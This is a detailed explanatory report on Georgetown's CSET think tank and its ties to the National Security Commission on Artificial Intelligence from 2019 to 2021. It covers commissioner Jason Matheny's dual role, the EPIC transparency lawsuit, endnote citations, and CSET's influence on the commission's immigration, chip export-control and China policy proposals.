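# CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2019 to 2021

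## What were CSET and the commission, and who worked for both?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and President on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. It was founded in January 2019, two months before the commission first met, and works on many of the same subjects, including AI talent, computer chips and China. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was one of the fifteen commissioners. The commission cited CSET research in its reports, and Congress wrote a number of the commission's proposals into law, so CSET had at least a possible way to influence federal AI policy in its first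 two years, though how much its research did so is harder to judge.

### How Congress set up the commission

Elise Stefanik, a Republican member of the House from New York, introduced a bill for a national AI commission on 20 March 2018. She describes it in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the record of a September 2020 hearing. Congress took up the idea in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly defense policy law, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The section required the commission to consider the "methods and means" of advancing AI for national security and defense. It listed ten topics, including American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, foreign investment and international cooperation, incentives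 to recruit and train AI talent, the risks of military use, ethics, and data standards. The law therefore put talent and foreign competition on the commission's agenda about five months before CSET existed.

Members of Congress chose twelve of the fifteen commissioners. The chair and the senior minority-party member of six committees each chose one, the Secretary of Defense chose two, and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. In Trump's signing statement, the White House (2018) welcomed the commission but pointed out that legislators would fill most of the seats on a body that the law placed in the executive branch. Commissioners counted as federal employees, though most kept their ordinary jobs. The nominators in the table below come from a list that NSCAI published with its final report, and the posts come from March 2019 talking points, which were among the files that NSCAI (2020) later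 had to release.

| Commissioner | Post in March 2019 | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Technical advisor to Alphabet, Google's parent company | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Senior counselor, Center for a New American Security | Sen. Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
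| Steve Chien | AI group supervisor, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | Fellow, Open Society Foundation | Rep. Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | Chief executive, In-Q-Tel | Sen. Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Kenneth Ford | Chief executive, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce (no member named) |
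| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Partner, Alsop Louie Partners | Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | Division director, SRI International | Defense Secretary James Mattis |
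| Jason Matheny | Founding director, CSET | Sen. Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
| Katharina McFarland | Consultant, Cypress International | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Secretary James Mattis |

Congress wanted an initial report by 9 February 2019, but the commissioners did not first meet until 11 March. They sent Congress a four-page initial report on 31 July, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), which began a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties nonprofit. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) followed in November with seven principles, five "lines of effort" (the areas into which the commission divided its work) and 27 initial judgments. Schmidt and Work said in it that they were not yet ready to make final recommendations.

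Under the 2018 law the commission would have closed on 1 October 2020, but Congress gave it one more year, with the final report due in March 2021. The commissioners changed their method and began sending Congress proposals in batches. The first batch, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), came out in March 2020 with draft legislative language attached. The House soon put eleven of its provisions, most of them about the AI workforce, into its version of the next NDAA. A second batch followed in July 2020 and a further interim report in October. NSCAI published its *Draft Final Report* (2021) in January 2021. On 1 March 2021, as Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported, the commissioners voted at a public meeting to approve the final text, which has sixteen chapters and detailed implementation plans called Blueprints for Action.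 The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021.

### CSET and its money

CSET began with a single five-year grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation whose reach in Washington later drew criticism. The foundation's page *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant as $55 million, awarded in January 2019. Open Philanthropy filed it under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

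Another total in circulation, $57 million, also includes smaller early gifts. The main one was $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, listed on the foundation's *Georgetown University* page. The total of more than $100 million dates from later, when CSET announced a third round of funding, $42 million, again from Open Philanthropy. So it is fair to say CSET had one main funder during the commission's years.

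Open Philanthropy described CSET's purpose as providing nonpartisan technical analysis and advice on emerging technologies and security. CSET collected and analyzed data, for instance on where AI researchers train and work, and wrote up the results for officials and legislators. The commission clearly had a use for this kind of work, since it had a deadline and a professional staff of only about twenty.

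### Matheny's two posts

Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, picked Matheny for the commission in 2018. A biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, gives the year, and the commission's draft biographies of 17 December 2018 already include him. The drafts describe him as a former director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services. They also mention his earlier work on existential risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a White House task force on AI research that he co-chaired, but not CSET. Three months later, in the talking points that followed its first meeting, the commission introduced him as founding director of CSET, which it misnamed the "Center on Security and Emerging Technology".

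Burr chose Matheny as a former head of intelligence research, before he headed a think tank. CSET had no reputation yet, so it cannot have owed its seat on the commission to one. But a foundation usually needs more than a few weeks to arrange a $55 million grant, so Matheny was probably planning CSET at about the time of his appointment. This is an inference from the dates, and the December biography neither supports nor contradicts it.

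Matheny held both posts from March 2019 until the final report, nearly the whole of the commission's working life. He joined the Biden administration later in 2021. His best-documented task was cooperation with allies, the fifth line of effort in the interim report. The podcast Eye on AI (2020) presented this as his line of effort in an episode of 27 May 2020. He spoke about his group's proposals for a senior official to act as the national security contact on AI, a working group of several allied countries on AI collaboration and on making their systems work together, and war games involving AI. CSET publicized the interview on its website and named both of his posts.

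He returned to the program on 24 August 2020 to explain the commission's recommendations on export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring specified goods, software or knowledge to foreign buyers. CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020) page for the episode also mentions AI safety and the difficulty of protecting digital assets such as algorithms and data. This interview is weaker evidence of his part in the commission's work than the one in May, when he discussed his own group's proposals. He was speaking for the commission on a subject that CSET also studied, which doesn't show that he wrote the recommendations.

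### Advisors, staff and a joint event

The evidence is weaker for people other than Matheny. Appendix 5 of the interim report lists sixteen advisors to the commission, including John Bansemer, Elsa Kania and Jeff Ding. The staff list in NSCAI's *Final Report* includes all three again as "outside contributors", along with Andrew Imbrie. These are the four names to check for a second tie to CSET, but neither list gives employers or dates of service. Someone who advised the commission in 2019 and joined CSET a year later would therefore appear the same as someone who held both posts at once. The lists prove that the four helped the commission, but not that any of them worked for CSET at the time. Without a biography dated to the same months, the overlap remains a possibility.

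The same caution applies to the paid staff. Some were direct hires, and others were civilians and military officers on loan from government departments, whose help the executive director acknowledged in the letter that opens NSCAI's *Final Report*. The commission's lists and released organizational papers document no one who moved between CSET and the commission's staff while the commission was operating.

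On 14 April 2021, six weeks after the vote on the final report, CSET held a public event on the report's recommendations with Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, and Justin Lynch, its director of research and analysis. CSET wrote that it had "partnered" with the commission for the event, which suggests good working relations between the staffs. But Congress already had the report by then, so the event is not evidence that CSET helped write it.

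### The EPIC lawsuit and the released files

Much of what outsiders know about the commission's inner workings is due to EPIC. By September 2019 the commission had held at least thirteen meetings, including working group meetings, and received more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public. EPIC had written to the commissioners in February to ask for public hearings. On 11 September it asked the commission for its records and access to its meetings, and on 27 September it sued.

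The case involved two laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. The government argued that the commission was not an agency and so did not have to release records to anyone. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument on 3 December 2019, and EPIC celebrated the ruling in *VICTORY* (2019). He reasoned from the text of the statutes that Congress had called the commission an establishment in the executive branch, that FOIA covers such establishments, and that nothing in the 2018 law exempted this one.

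The government then argued instead that a body subject to FOIA could not also be subject to FACA. McFadden held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), dated 1 June, that the commission had to obey both. He compared it to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because FOIA looks back to existing documents and FACA looks forward to future meetings. He dismissed EPIC's claims under a third statute for lack of jurisdiction. The commission held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020), and EPIC (2021) announced a settlement in July 2021.

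In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners say they are committed to transparency "as a Federal Advisory Committee", and count five public plenary sessions, more than 2,500 released pages and more than 700 pages of drafts open to comment. These figures may well be right. However, the government had argued in court that the commission was not a federal advisory committee, and the commission held all of its public sessions after the government lost.

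The organizational papers that the commission released in April 2020 mention CSET only as Matheny's employer. One undated set of slides proposes five working groups. The fifth, on international competitiveness, has "export controls" and "immigration" at the top of its list of topics. The commissioners settled on four groups at their meeting of 11 March 2019, so the slides are presumably older than that. If so, two of the subjects on which CSET later supplied research were already in the commission's plans when CSET was at most a few weeks old. Matheny may have suggested these subjects himself, as the slides do not name their author.

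For comparison, an index of records that NSCAI (2020) compiled for the court that July lists a 50-page draft report on AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where vice chairman Robert Work was senior counselor. The commission withheld the draft, dated 11 September 2019, in full as closely held commercial information, and CNAS published the report itself. The commission therefore received unpublished work from at least one think tank with a tie to a commissioner. The April papers contain nothing equivalent from CSET, though a commissioner who ran the institute would have had little need to be sent its drafts.

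### Was there a conflict of interest?

Matheny helped decide what the commission would recommend, and his own institute supplied some of the analysis the commission relied on. This would be a problem even if everyone acted in good faith, because a commissioner is likely to know his own researchers' work better than other people's and to find it more convincing. CSET also had something to gain. It was new and depended on grants, the first of which Dewey Murdick, its later director, called "basically a risk". Such a center would want to show funders that a federal commission had cited its work when it sought to renew its grants. The commission's meetings were closed for the first sixteen months, so outsiders could not watch how the commissioners handled the matter.

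Critics at the time had bigger concerns. In January 2019 C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* predicted, from the membership alone, that the commission's conclusions would suit the technology sector and the intelligence services. EPIC drew attention to the ethics disclosure form that Schmidt filed with the commission, which ran to 38 pages instead of the usual dozen. Compared with the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, whose companies sell computing to the government, the director of a university think tank had little money at stake. His interest was in ideas and evidence, which a financial disclosure form is arguably poorly suited to reveal.

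The reply to the objection is that Congress's committees deliberately chose people who were running AI companies, laboratories and research centers, because they knew the subject. A rule against commissioners whose employers held views on AI policy would have excluded most of the people in the table above. The list of organizations that the commission's staff consulted in 2019 includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft, In-Q-Tel and CNAS, each of which had someone on the commission. Matheny was one of fifteen commissioners, and they reached their final report by consensus. The reports also have endnotes, so readers can see which statements rest on CSET publications and check them.

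The reply seems sound on the endnotes, but it is weaker on everything outside them. The 2019 consultation list includes "Georgetown University" but not CSET, although it names other think tanks individually, and the final report's list of commissioners gives Matheny's affiliation only as Georgetown. A reader who did not already know about CSET would not have learned from either entry that a commissioner ran a policy institute working on the commission's questions. That reader also could not have told where any of the advisors worked, because their names were listed without their employers.

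## How much CSET research did the commission use, and what did it take on talent?

In its interim report of November 2019, the commission relied on CSET most visibly for research on talent. CSET appears in nine of the report's 239 endnotes, eight of which cite its publications or testimony. Two papers on AI talent, both from September 2019, account for six of those eight. One of the others cites a study of China's access to foreign AI technology, and the other cites testimony to a congressional commission by Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy. In the ninth note, the commission thanked CSET's staff for analysis they had submitted on cooperation with allies.

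### Counting the endnotes

CSET appears in nine notes, a good number for an institute that was ten months old, but other sources appear about as often. CNAS, Robert Work's think tank, appears in ten, and Work co-wrote one of the papers. Elsa Kania, one of the commission's advisors, wrote or co-wrote the CNAS works in five of those ten notes. One of the five gives her affiliation in July 2019 as CNAS, though she could also have held a post elsewhere.

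The commission also cited a few individual works several times. It cited an AI study by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in seven notes, a 2019 task force report from the Council on Foreign Relations, *Innovation and National Security*, in five, and a working paper that a University of Pennsylvania research team wrote for the commission in four. The last column of the table covers only the 35 endnotes to the chapter on training and recruiting AI talent.

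| Source | Endnotes in the interim report | Works cited | Endnotes in the talent chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| CSET | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Lincoln Laboratory study | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Council on Foreign Relations task force | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| University of Pennsylvania working paper | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Even in the talent chapter, the commission cited the Council on Foreign Relations more often than CSET. The other three notes citing CSET's talent papers are in an earlier part of the report, on worrying trends and American advantages. All these figures come from a report the commission finished in CSET's first year, so they don't show how often it cited CSET in 2020 and 2021.

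A citation shows that someone on the commission's staff had the work and thought it good enough to support a sentence, but not whether the sentence came from the work. A writer who already holds a view and then looks for a source will produce the same endnote as a writer whom the source persuaded.

The notes also differ in how strongly they show the commission's interest in CSET's work. The commission cited a 2017 *New York Times* article for its statement that private employers often pay several times a government salary, and added a CSET paper after the words "see also". The statement would have been the same without the CSET paper. Endnote 150 is much better evidence. In it, the commission wrote that CSET had developed proposals on AI and immigration, which the commission would examine "along with other perspectives".

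Counting endnotes can also miss influence, because a commissioner who ran the institute could raise ideas from its research in a meeting that never appeared in an endnote.

### The two CSET papers

Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) based *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, which they called a preliminary assessment, on data from government agencies and background discussions with people who had a stake in AI and immigration. According to CSET's summary, they concluded that immigration policy was making the American AI sector less competitive for talent. Most of the basic problems had existed for years or decades, but recent policy changes had made them materially worse. The law favored large companies and made it hard for workers to change jobs, which hurt startups and would-be founders.

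CSET's announcement, *Restrictive Immigration Policies Threaten U.S. AI Sector*, listed three groups of recommendations: new immigration pathways for AI students, workers and entrepreneurs; changes to the regulations and administrative policies that made AI talent harder to recruit and keep; and a review of existing measures against illicit technology transfer.

*Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) had a wider subject. It collected what was known about AI talent in the United States and abroad, set priorities for policymakers and listed open research questions. According to CSET, it found a worldwide shortage of AI talent, American reliance on foreigners to fill the gap, and growing competition among countries for students, workers and entrepreneurs. It too recommended immigration reform.

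Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold worked on both papers, so the papers are not independent, and the six endnotes rest on one small team's reading of the evidence. Readers cannot check the background discussions, and employers and founders stand to gain from looser visa rules, so the discussions are weaker evidence than the agency data.

### What the commission took from them in 2019

The commission took three claims about supply and competition from the papers almost word for word. It quoted Arnold and colleagues' forecast that American demand for AI talent would far outpace domestic supply, and their finding that other countries, including China and American allies, had stepped up efforts to recruit AI talent based in the United States. It took the third claim from Zwetsloot and colleagues, who stated that most workers in AI-related jobs and most students in AI-related graduate programs were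 not originally from the United States.

The third claim supports one of the firmest judgments in the talent chapter, that the American talent pool "depends heavily on international students and workers". CSET's papers gave NSCAI convenient figures and wording, but the commission had plenty of other evidence and could have reached the same judgment without them. The Pennsylvania team had found that foreigners without permanent residence earned almost 60 percent of the AI degrees from American universities. The head of the Allen Institute, an AI research organization, had said that two-thirds of its research scientists were immigrants. According to the *Global AI Talent Report* for 2019, about a third of AI researchers worked for an employer outside the country where they had earned their PhD, and the United States attracted more of them than any other country.

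The evidence that the United States was losing its appeal was weaker. The commission saw "troublesome signs" of this and cited the CSET passage on foreign recruitment. It also cited a statement by Canada's immigration minister that a fast-track visa program had drawn several thousand people from the United States since 2017, and a fall in the number of new international students at American colleges from 300,743 in 2015 to 271,738 in 2017. That drop of almost 10 percent covers students of every subject, so it may have had little to do with AI.

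The commission's account of American advantages, however, used a more encouraging figure from Zwetsloot and colleagues. About 80 percent of international students who earned computer science PhDs in the United States, including those from China, stayed after graduating. The two passages are compatible, since a country can keep most of its graduates while its rivals try harder to recruit them, but together they describe a risk of losing talent more than a loss that had already happened.

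### One proposal from 2019 to 2021

The commission's use of CSET's ideas is easiest to follow in the case of foreign students who want to stay. Arnold and colleagues argued that most of the best candidates wanted to come permanently and needed a "clear and realistic path toward long-term legal status", which in practice means a green card, the permit for permanent residence. A later CSET paper cited an estimate that an Indian with an AI PhD whose employer applied for a green card would wait around 50 years unless Congress changed the law. It also linked immigration obstacles to graduates' choice of employer. Among graduates who entered the private sector, more than 40 percent of Americans worked at small companies, compared with fewer than 20 percent of international graduates.

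In November 2019 the commission wrote that the United States should strengthen high-skilled immigration opportunities for the world's most talented scientists and engineers, but it did not choose a method. In endnote 150, attached to that statement, it promised to look at CSET's proposals. In a different chapter, on protecting technology, it listed ways for foreign students to stay after their studies among the ideas it was examining.

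NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) came out in October with 66 recommendations. In the opening letter, Schmidt and Work named three ways to address the shortage of technical talent in government and the country: better science and technology education, recruitment of "the best minds from around the world", and training for the national security workforce. Immigration, which the commission had previously been studying, was now one of its main themes.

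Chapter 10 of NSCAI's *The Final Report* (2021) is about the global competition for scarce talent. Its proposals include green cards for foreign students who complete PhDs in AI and other scientific and technical fields at American universities. CSET's *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness* described immigration policy as a significant part of the report's recommendations.

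Both CSET and the commission proposed giving permanent status to foreign students trained in the United States. CSET wrote about AI students, workers and entrepreneurs, while the commission's green card proposal extends to PhD graduates in other technical fields.

The commission also gave immigration reform less weight in its plans than CSET's two papers did. Its interim report had already treated education at home as the long-term answer and high-skilled immigration as the quick one. Its detailed plan for Chapter 10, *The Talent Competition*, proposed a second National Defense Education Act. The original law, from the Eisenhower years, had paid for more college degrees and more mathematics and science teachers.

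Endnote 150 is the explicit link between CSET's immigration proposals and the commission's work. It shows that the commission knew of the proposals 16 months before the final report and intended to consider them. It is reasonable to infer that CSET's work encouraged the commission to take up immigration. It is harder to credit CSET with the green card proposal. CSET itself wrote that most of the faults in the immigration system were years or decades old, so many other people had had time to think of the same remedy.

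### Talent proposals with other origins

Immigration could do little to relieve the government's shortage of technical staff, one of the commission's main concerns, because many national security jobs require citizenship and a security clearance. The commission acknowledged these limits in endnote 150 and expected them to make partnerships with companies and universities more important. It took its ideas for the government's own workforce mostly from sources other than CSET.

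The Digital Service Academy, a proposed school to train digital experts for government, for example, went from a cited outside idea to a formal recommendation in about eight months. In its interim report, the commission mentioned only that "some" had called for one, and cited the Council on Foreign Relations task force. In its second batch of proposals, in July 2020, the commission recommended the academy, together with a National Reserve Digital Corps. CSET's immigration work followed a similar course, so there is no need to assume that Matheny's seat on the commission gave it special treatment.

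The AI workforce model in the interim report had a different beginning. The commission's staff developed it with two Defense Department bodies, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department on technology, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was set up to speed the military's use of AI. They drew on more than 30 briefings with companies, consultants, government AI offices and personnel experts. The model divides an AI workforce into seven types:

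- AI experts, with training equivalent to a PhD, who design systems and oversee their testing
- AI developers, who prepare data and train models
- deployment specialists, who install and maintain the systems
- end users
- tactical leaders without a technical background
- strategic leaders without a technical background
- support staff, such as lawyers and contracting officers

Developers in this model need only the equivalent of an associate or bachelor's degree, so the government could train many of them itself. The main lesson was that the Defense Department needed far more than a small group of highly educated specialists. CSET's papers, which looked at graduate students and international competition, dealt with a different part of the problem.

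Much of the remaining work on the talent chapter was the commission's own. Reliable figures on the federal AI workforce were hard to collect, so the staff relied on more than 50 interviews between May and August 2019. The commission used these and other sources to develop practical suggestions, such as bonuses for employees who complete AI courses and extra pay for service members who can code, as the military already gives for foreign languages. Three of the chapter's 35 endnotes refer to CSET. In 2021 the commission again treated government talent and the international competition for talent separately, covering the first in Chapter 6, *Technical Talent in Government*, and the second in Chapter 10.

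### Was reliance on foreign students a security risk?

The commission took seriously the objection that a country that trains its rivals' scientists may lose its technology to them. In its interim report, it cited the Justice Department's statement that more than 90 percent of the department's cases alleging economic espionage for a foreign state between 2011 and 2018 involved China. It also described researchers at American universities who had set up parallel laboratories in China to commercialize work done in the United States, and Chinese military scientists who had trained abroad. The Justice Department's figure partly reflects where investigators chose to look. The commission worried that imprecise investigations could make people feel under suspicion because of their ethnic or national origin.

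The commission wanted to keep admitting foreign students but screen some of them more closely. The ideas under study in 2019 included stricter visa checks for Chinese researchers with risk indicators, such as ties to the Chinese military, and classifying some federally funded AI research. The commission also wanted the government to give universities more declassified information and clearer guidance. But it conceded that China's research system is opaque and that the Chinese military can draw on the country's universities and companies at will. Visa officers would therefore struggle to tell which applicants had military ties, and the screening would work best against the most obvious cases.

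Arnold and colleagues asked Congress and the relevant agencies to thoroughly review existing measures against technology transfer, as part of the same program that would open new routes for immigrants. The 80 percent stay rate helps their case, because a scientist who settles in the United States mostly adds to American research. It does not fully answer the objection, since a fairly small number of people who leave could take valuable knowledge with them, and someone can live in the United States and still run a laboratory in China.

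By March 2021 the commission was presenting the loss of talent as a security risk in its own right. Commissioner Gilman Louie urged two House subcommittees not to give away the American advantage, The Washington Times (2021) reported. He told them that China knew it could not compete with the top 1 percent of American AI talent. This is a strong argument for keeping people who would stay if the law let them, but it is weaker for students who always meant to go home. For those students, the commission still depended on the visa checks.

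## What did CSET contribute on chips, China and allies?

The commission called for export controls on chip-making machines in its interim report of November 2019, without citing any CSET work on chips. By March 2021 it was using a CSET brief for the technical details of those controls. CSET researchers more clearly influenced the commission's work on how China acquires foreign technology and why the United States needed allies to respond.

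### Why the commission wanted to control chip-making machines

In its interim report, NSCAI linked a country's AI capabilities to the equipment used to make chips. AI programs run on computer chips, and a country with better access to advanced chips can run more capable programs. Making those chips takes semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), which is so costly and difficult to build that few companies can do it. About 90 percent of the SME industry is in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The allied lead is even greater in photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Dutch and Japanese firms make nearly all of the advanced photolithography tools.

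Three friendly governments, acting together, could therefore limit who makes advanced chips. The commission insisted on joint action because, it argued, if the United States restricted sales alone, American firms would lose business and research would move abroad, while the buyer could still get the equipment elsewhere. Even joint controls might cut American companies off from markets and suppliers, so the commission suggested pairing them with more federal spending on chip research.

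The lithography point matters more to this argument than the 90 percent figure. A large share of an industry gives a government little power if the remaining firms sell a substitute, but a chip factory can't use anything else in place of a lithography machine.

None of the five endnotes to this passage cites CSET. The sources include the consulting firm McKinsey, the Congressional Research Service and the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. The commission gave no source for the 90 percent figure, which could have come from a briefing, its own staff or Matheny.

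The US government was also already acting on the idea. According to NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) for Chapter 14 of its final report, American officials pressed the Netherlands hard in 2019 to stop the Dutch firm ASML from selling an advanced lithography machine to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. The contract expired before ASML delivered the machine. The commission therefore did not need a think tank's research to know that Dutch export licenses mattered.

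### CSET's chip research and the final report

Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow who had studied physics and worked in intellectual property law, wrote many of the center's reports on chips. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) described the existing export controls in October 2020, eleven months after the interim report. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, 2021), published in January 2021, examined each part of chip production and identified where the United States and its allies had the most leverage. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a companion brief published the same month, contained the policy advice and listed the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips among the aims of policy.

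The commission cited this last brief twice in the Chapter 14 blueprint. The first citation supports a technical statement about two kinds of lithography machine. Only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can mass-produce chips at the 5-nanometer "node", or manufacturing generation (smaller numbers are newer). Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, an older type, are the only others that can mass-produce chips at 28 nanometers or below, and the better ones can produce chips below 16 nanometers.

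The commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt "presumptive denial" for both kinds of machine, meaning officials would normally refuse licenses to export them to China. Khan's figures show that ArF immersion machines also make chips several generations behind the best, so denying them to China would affect much more than its most advanced factories. NSCAI accepted this, and expected the controls to hurt some of China's older production by making equipment harder to repair.

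The second citation is better evidence of influence. The commission wrote that if the existing controls failed to slow China, the government could consider joining Japan and the United Kingdom in restricting more types of equipment, such as atomic layer etching tools. These tools remove material from a chip in very thin layers. The commission had not mentioned them in its 2019 case for controls, and it cited only Khan's brief for the suggestion. However, the suggestion was a fallback for the government to study, and the main proposal was older than the brief.

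Khan's brief also came out 14 months after the commission first proposed joint controls on SME, so it could not have prompted that proposal. It appeared in the same month as the commission's draft final report, and no released record shows that Matheny passed on its findings earlier. The documented contribution is greater precision about which machines to restrict.

CSET and the commission also listed similar machine parts. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* recommended allied controls on the components China would need to build its own advanced tools, including specialized light sources, laser amplifiers and optics for EUV machines. In the blueprint, the commission named EUV light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers, but it did not cite the CSET paper. The resemblance may reflect shared work, but anyone listing the critical parts of an EUV machine would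 probably name the same ones.

Others were giving similar advice. In September 2020 ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, proposed that allied nations work together to develop semiconductor technology, support the industry and protect what they had (ITIF 2020). Agreement between CSET and the commission on allied controls is therefore weak evidence that one persuaded the other.

The commission's aims for SME controls had changed since 2019. The interim report presented the controls mainly as a way to keep allied firms dominant and the US government supplied with chips. *Technology Protection*, the commission's summary of Chapter 14, said that export controls should also slow rivals' efforts to develop their own industries in sensitive technologies.

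In Chapter 13, on microelectronics, NSCAI called for the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries. It appears to have based this target on the lead the country already had. According to an article quoted by WestExec, a consulting firm, Robert Work said when the commission presented the final report that the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware. He warned that it could fall two generations behind if China absorbed Taiwan, which made much of that hardware.

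Export controls could do nothing about that danger, so the commission also proposed a tax credit for investment in American chip production and funding for the tools needed to make chips at 3 nanometers and beyond. This part of the plan developed from NSCAI's October 2020 report, which had made a resilient domestic chip industry one of its eight main ideas. Neither Work's remarks nor the blueprint's endnote on the two-generation goal mentions CSET.

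The commission wanted chips themselves to stay on sale because it thought that sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors would seriously damage American industry. It proposed that sellers of the most powerful AI chips report their sales every quarter and certify that Chinese customers would not use the chips for human rights abuses. Withholding chipmaking machines while selling chips would fit Khan's aim of keeping China dependent on foreign suppliers, but the commission did not cite Khan for this combination.

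Much of the rest of the export control plan addressed weak administration. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls. By March 2021 the department had not identified any, and the commission asked for first lists by the end of the year. The department's committee of outside technical experts did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The commission cited no CSET work for these recommendations.

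### What the commission took from CSET on China

Helen Toner of CSET testified on 7 June 2019 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress. NSCAI cited her testimony on data in its interim report. NSCAI argued that data help only with particular applications, whereas many people expected China to benefit from its huge population and weak privacy protection because AI systems learn from data. In NSCAI's view, China's data gave the country an unmatched understanding of Chinese consumers, for example, but perhaps no wider advantage.

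This usefully corrected a common fear, though the commission may not have learned of it from Matheny. Elsa Kania and Jeff Ding, two of the commission's advisors, testified at the same hearing, and the commission cited them too, so its staff evidently read the whole hearing.

CSET's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* lists the other subjects Toner covered. She explained why AI is not a typical dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses, and described the value of open research and the harm to the United States from restrictions that were not highly targeted. In its interim report, the commission similarly wrote that the dual-use label failed to capture how widely AI applies, and that any controls must be "narrowly tailored". It did not cite Toner for either statement, and the technology companies represented on the commission would also have wanted narrow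 controls.

Toner argued that discussions of abuses in Xinjiang, the region where China has persecuted Uighurs and other Muslim minorities, should not be closely tied to discussions of AI. But the commission repeatedly linked the two. It accused China of using AI to build a "dystopian surveillance state", and made repression in Xinjiang part of its case for American leadership in the technology.

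CSET's work on technology transfer was also more measured than some of the commission's language. In September 2019 CSET published a paper by William Hannas and Huey-meei Chang on China's access to foreign AI technology. In an endnote, the commission summarized the paper's main finding, that China acquired this technology mostly by legal means, although cyber theft and industrial espionage attracted the most attention. China bought technology directly, entered joint ventures, invested in foreign companies and sent students abroad. In the main text, the commission wrote only that some of China's methods were legal and some were not.

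By 2021 the distinction had become less clear. In its summary of Chapter 14, NSCAI put the cost of China's "theft of U.S. technology" at $300 billion to $600 billion a year, a figure from William Evanina, the head of a US counterintelligence agency. NSCAI counted commercial deals that gave China access to intellectual property as a form of theft, alongside espionage and evasion of export controls. Hannas and Chang had treated purchases and joint ventures as mostly legal. The difference matters for policy because the police can pursue theft but can't stop lawful sales without new rules.

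The commission's recommendations did, however, address the legal routes. It asked Congress to make investors from China, Russia and several other countries disclose even minority investments in sensitive technologies to the government committee that reviews foreign investment. Disclosure would be a poor defense against spies, but it was a reasonable response to the problem Hannas and Chang described. The commission cited their paper again in the blueprint, this time for its statement that China used recruitment programs to gain a "high ground" of AI experts.

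The commission also wrote that the United States could counter the Chinese government without cutting most research ties with China, and that 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese PhD-level talent trained at American universities stayed after graduating. The figure came from a paper by Remco Zwetsloot, who had co-written CSET's two talent papers, but a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University published it rather than CSET.

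CSET also made a smaller contribution by translating Chinese policy documents. The commission cited CSET's English version of a Chinese government strategy when it stated that China aimed to become a science and technology "superpower" by 2050. Such translations let the commission's staff quote Chinese policy directly, whether or not they agreed with CSET's own opinions.

### Cooperation with allies

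The most direct evidence that CSET staff worked for the commission concerns allies. In the interim report, NSCAI wrote that the government would have to overcome technical, legal and organizational barriers to cooperating on AI, "even with close allies". In endnote 176 to that sentence, it thanked CSET's staff for "submitting helpful analysis on these issues". CSET must have submitted the analysis by November 2019, and it went to the commission's fifth line of effort, which Matheny later presented in public.

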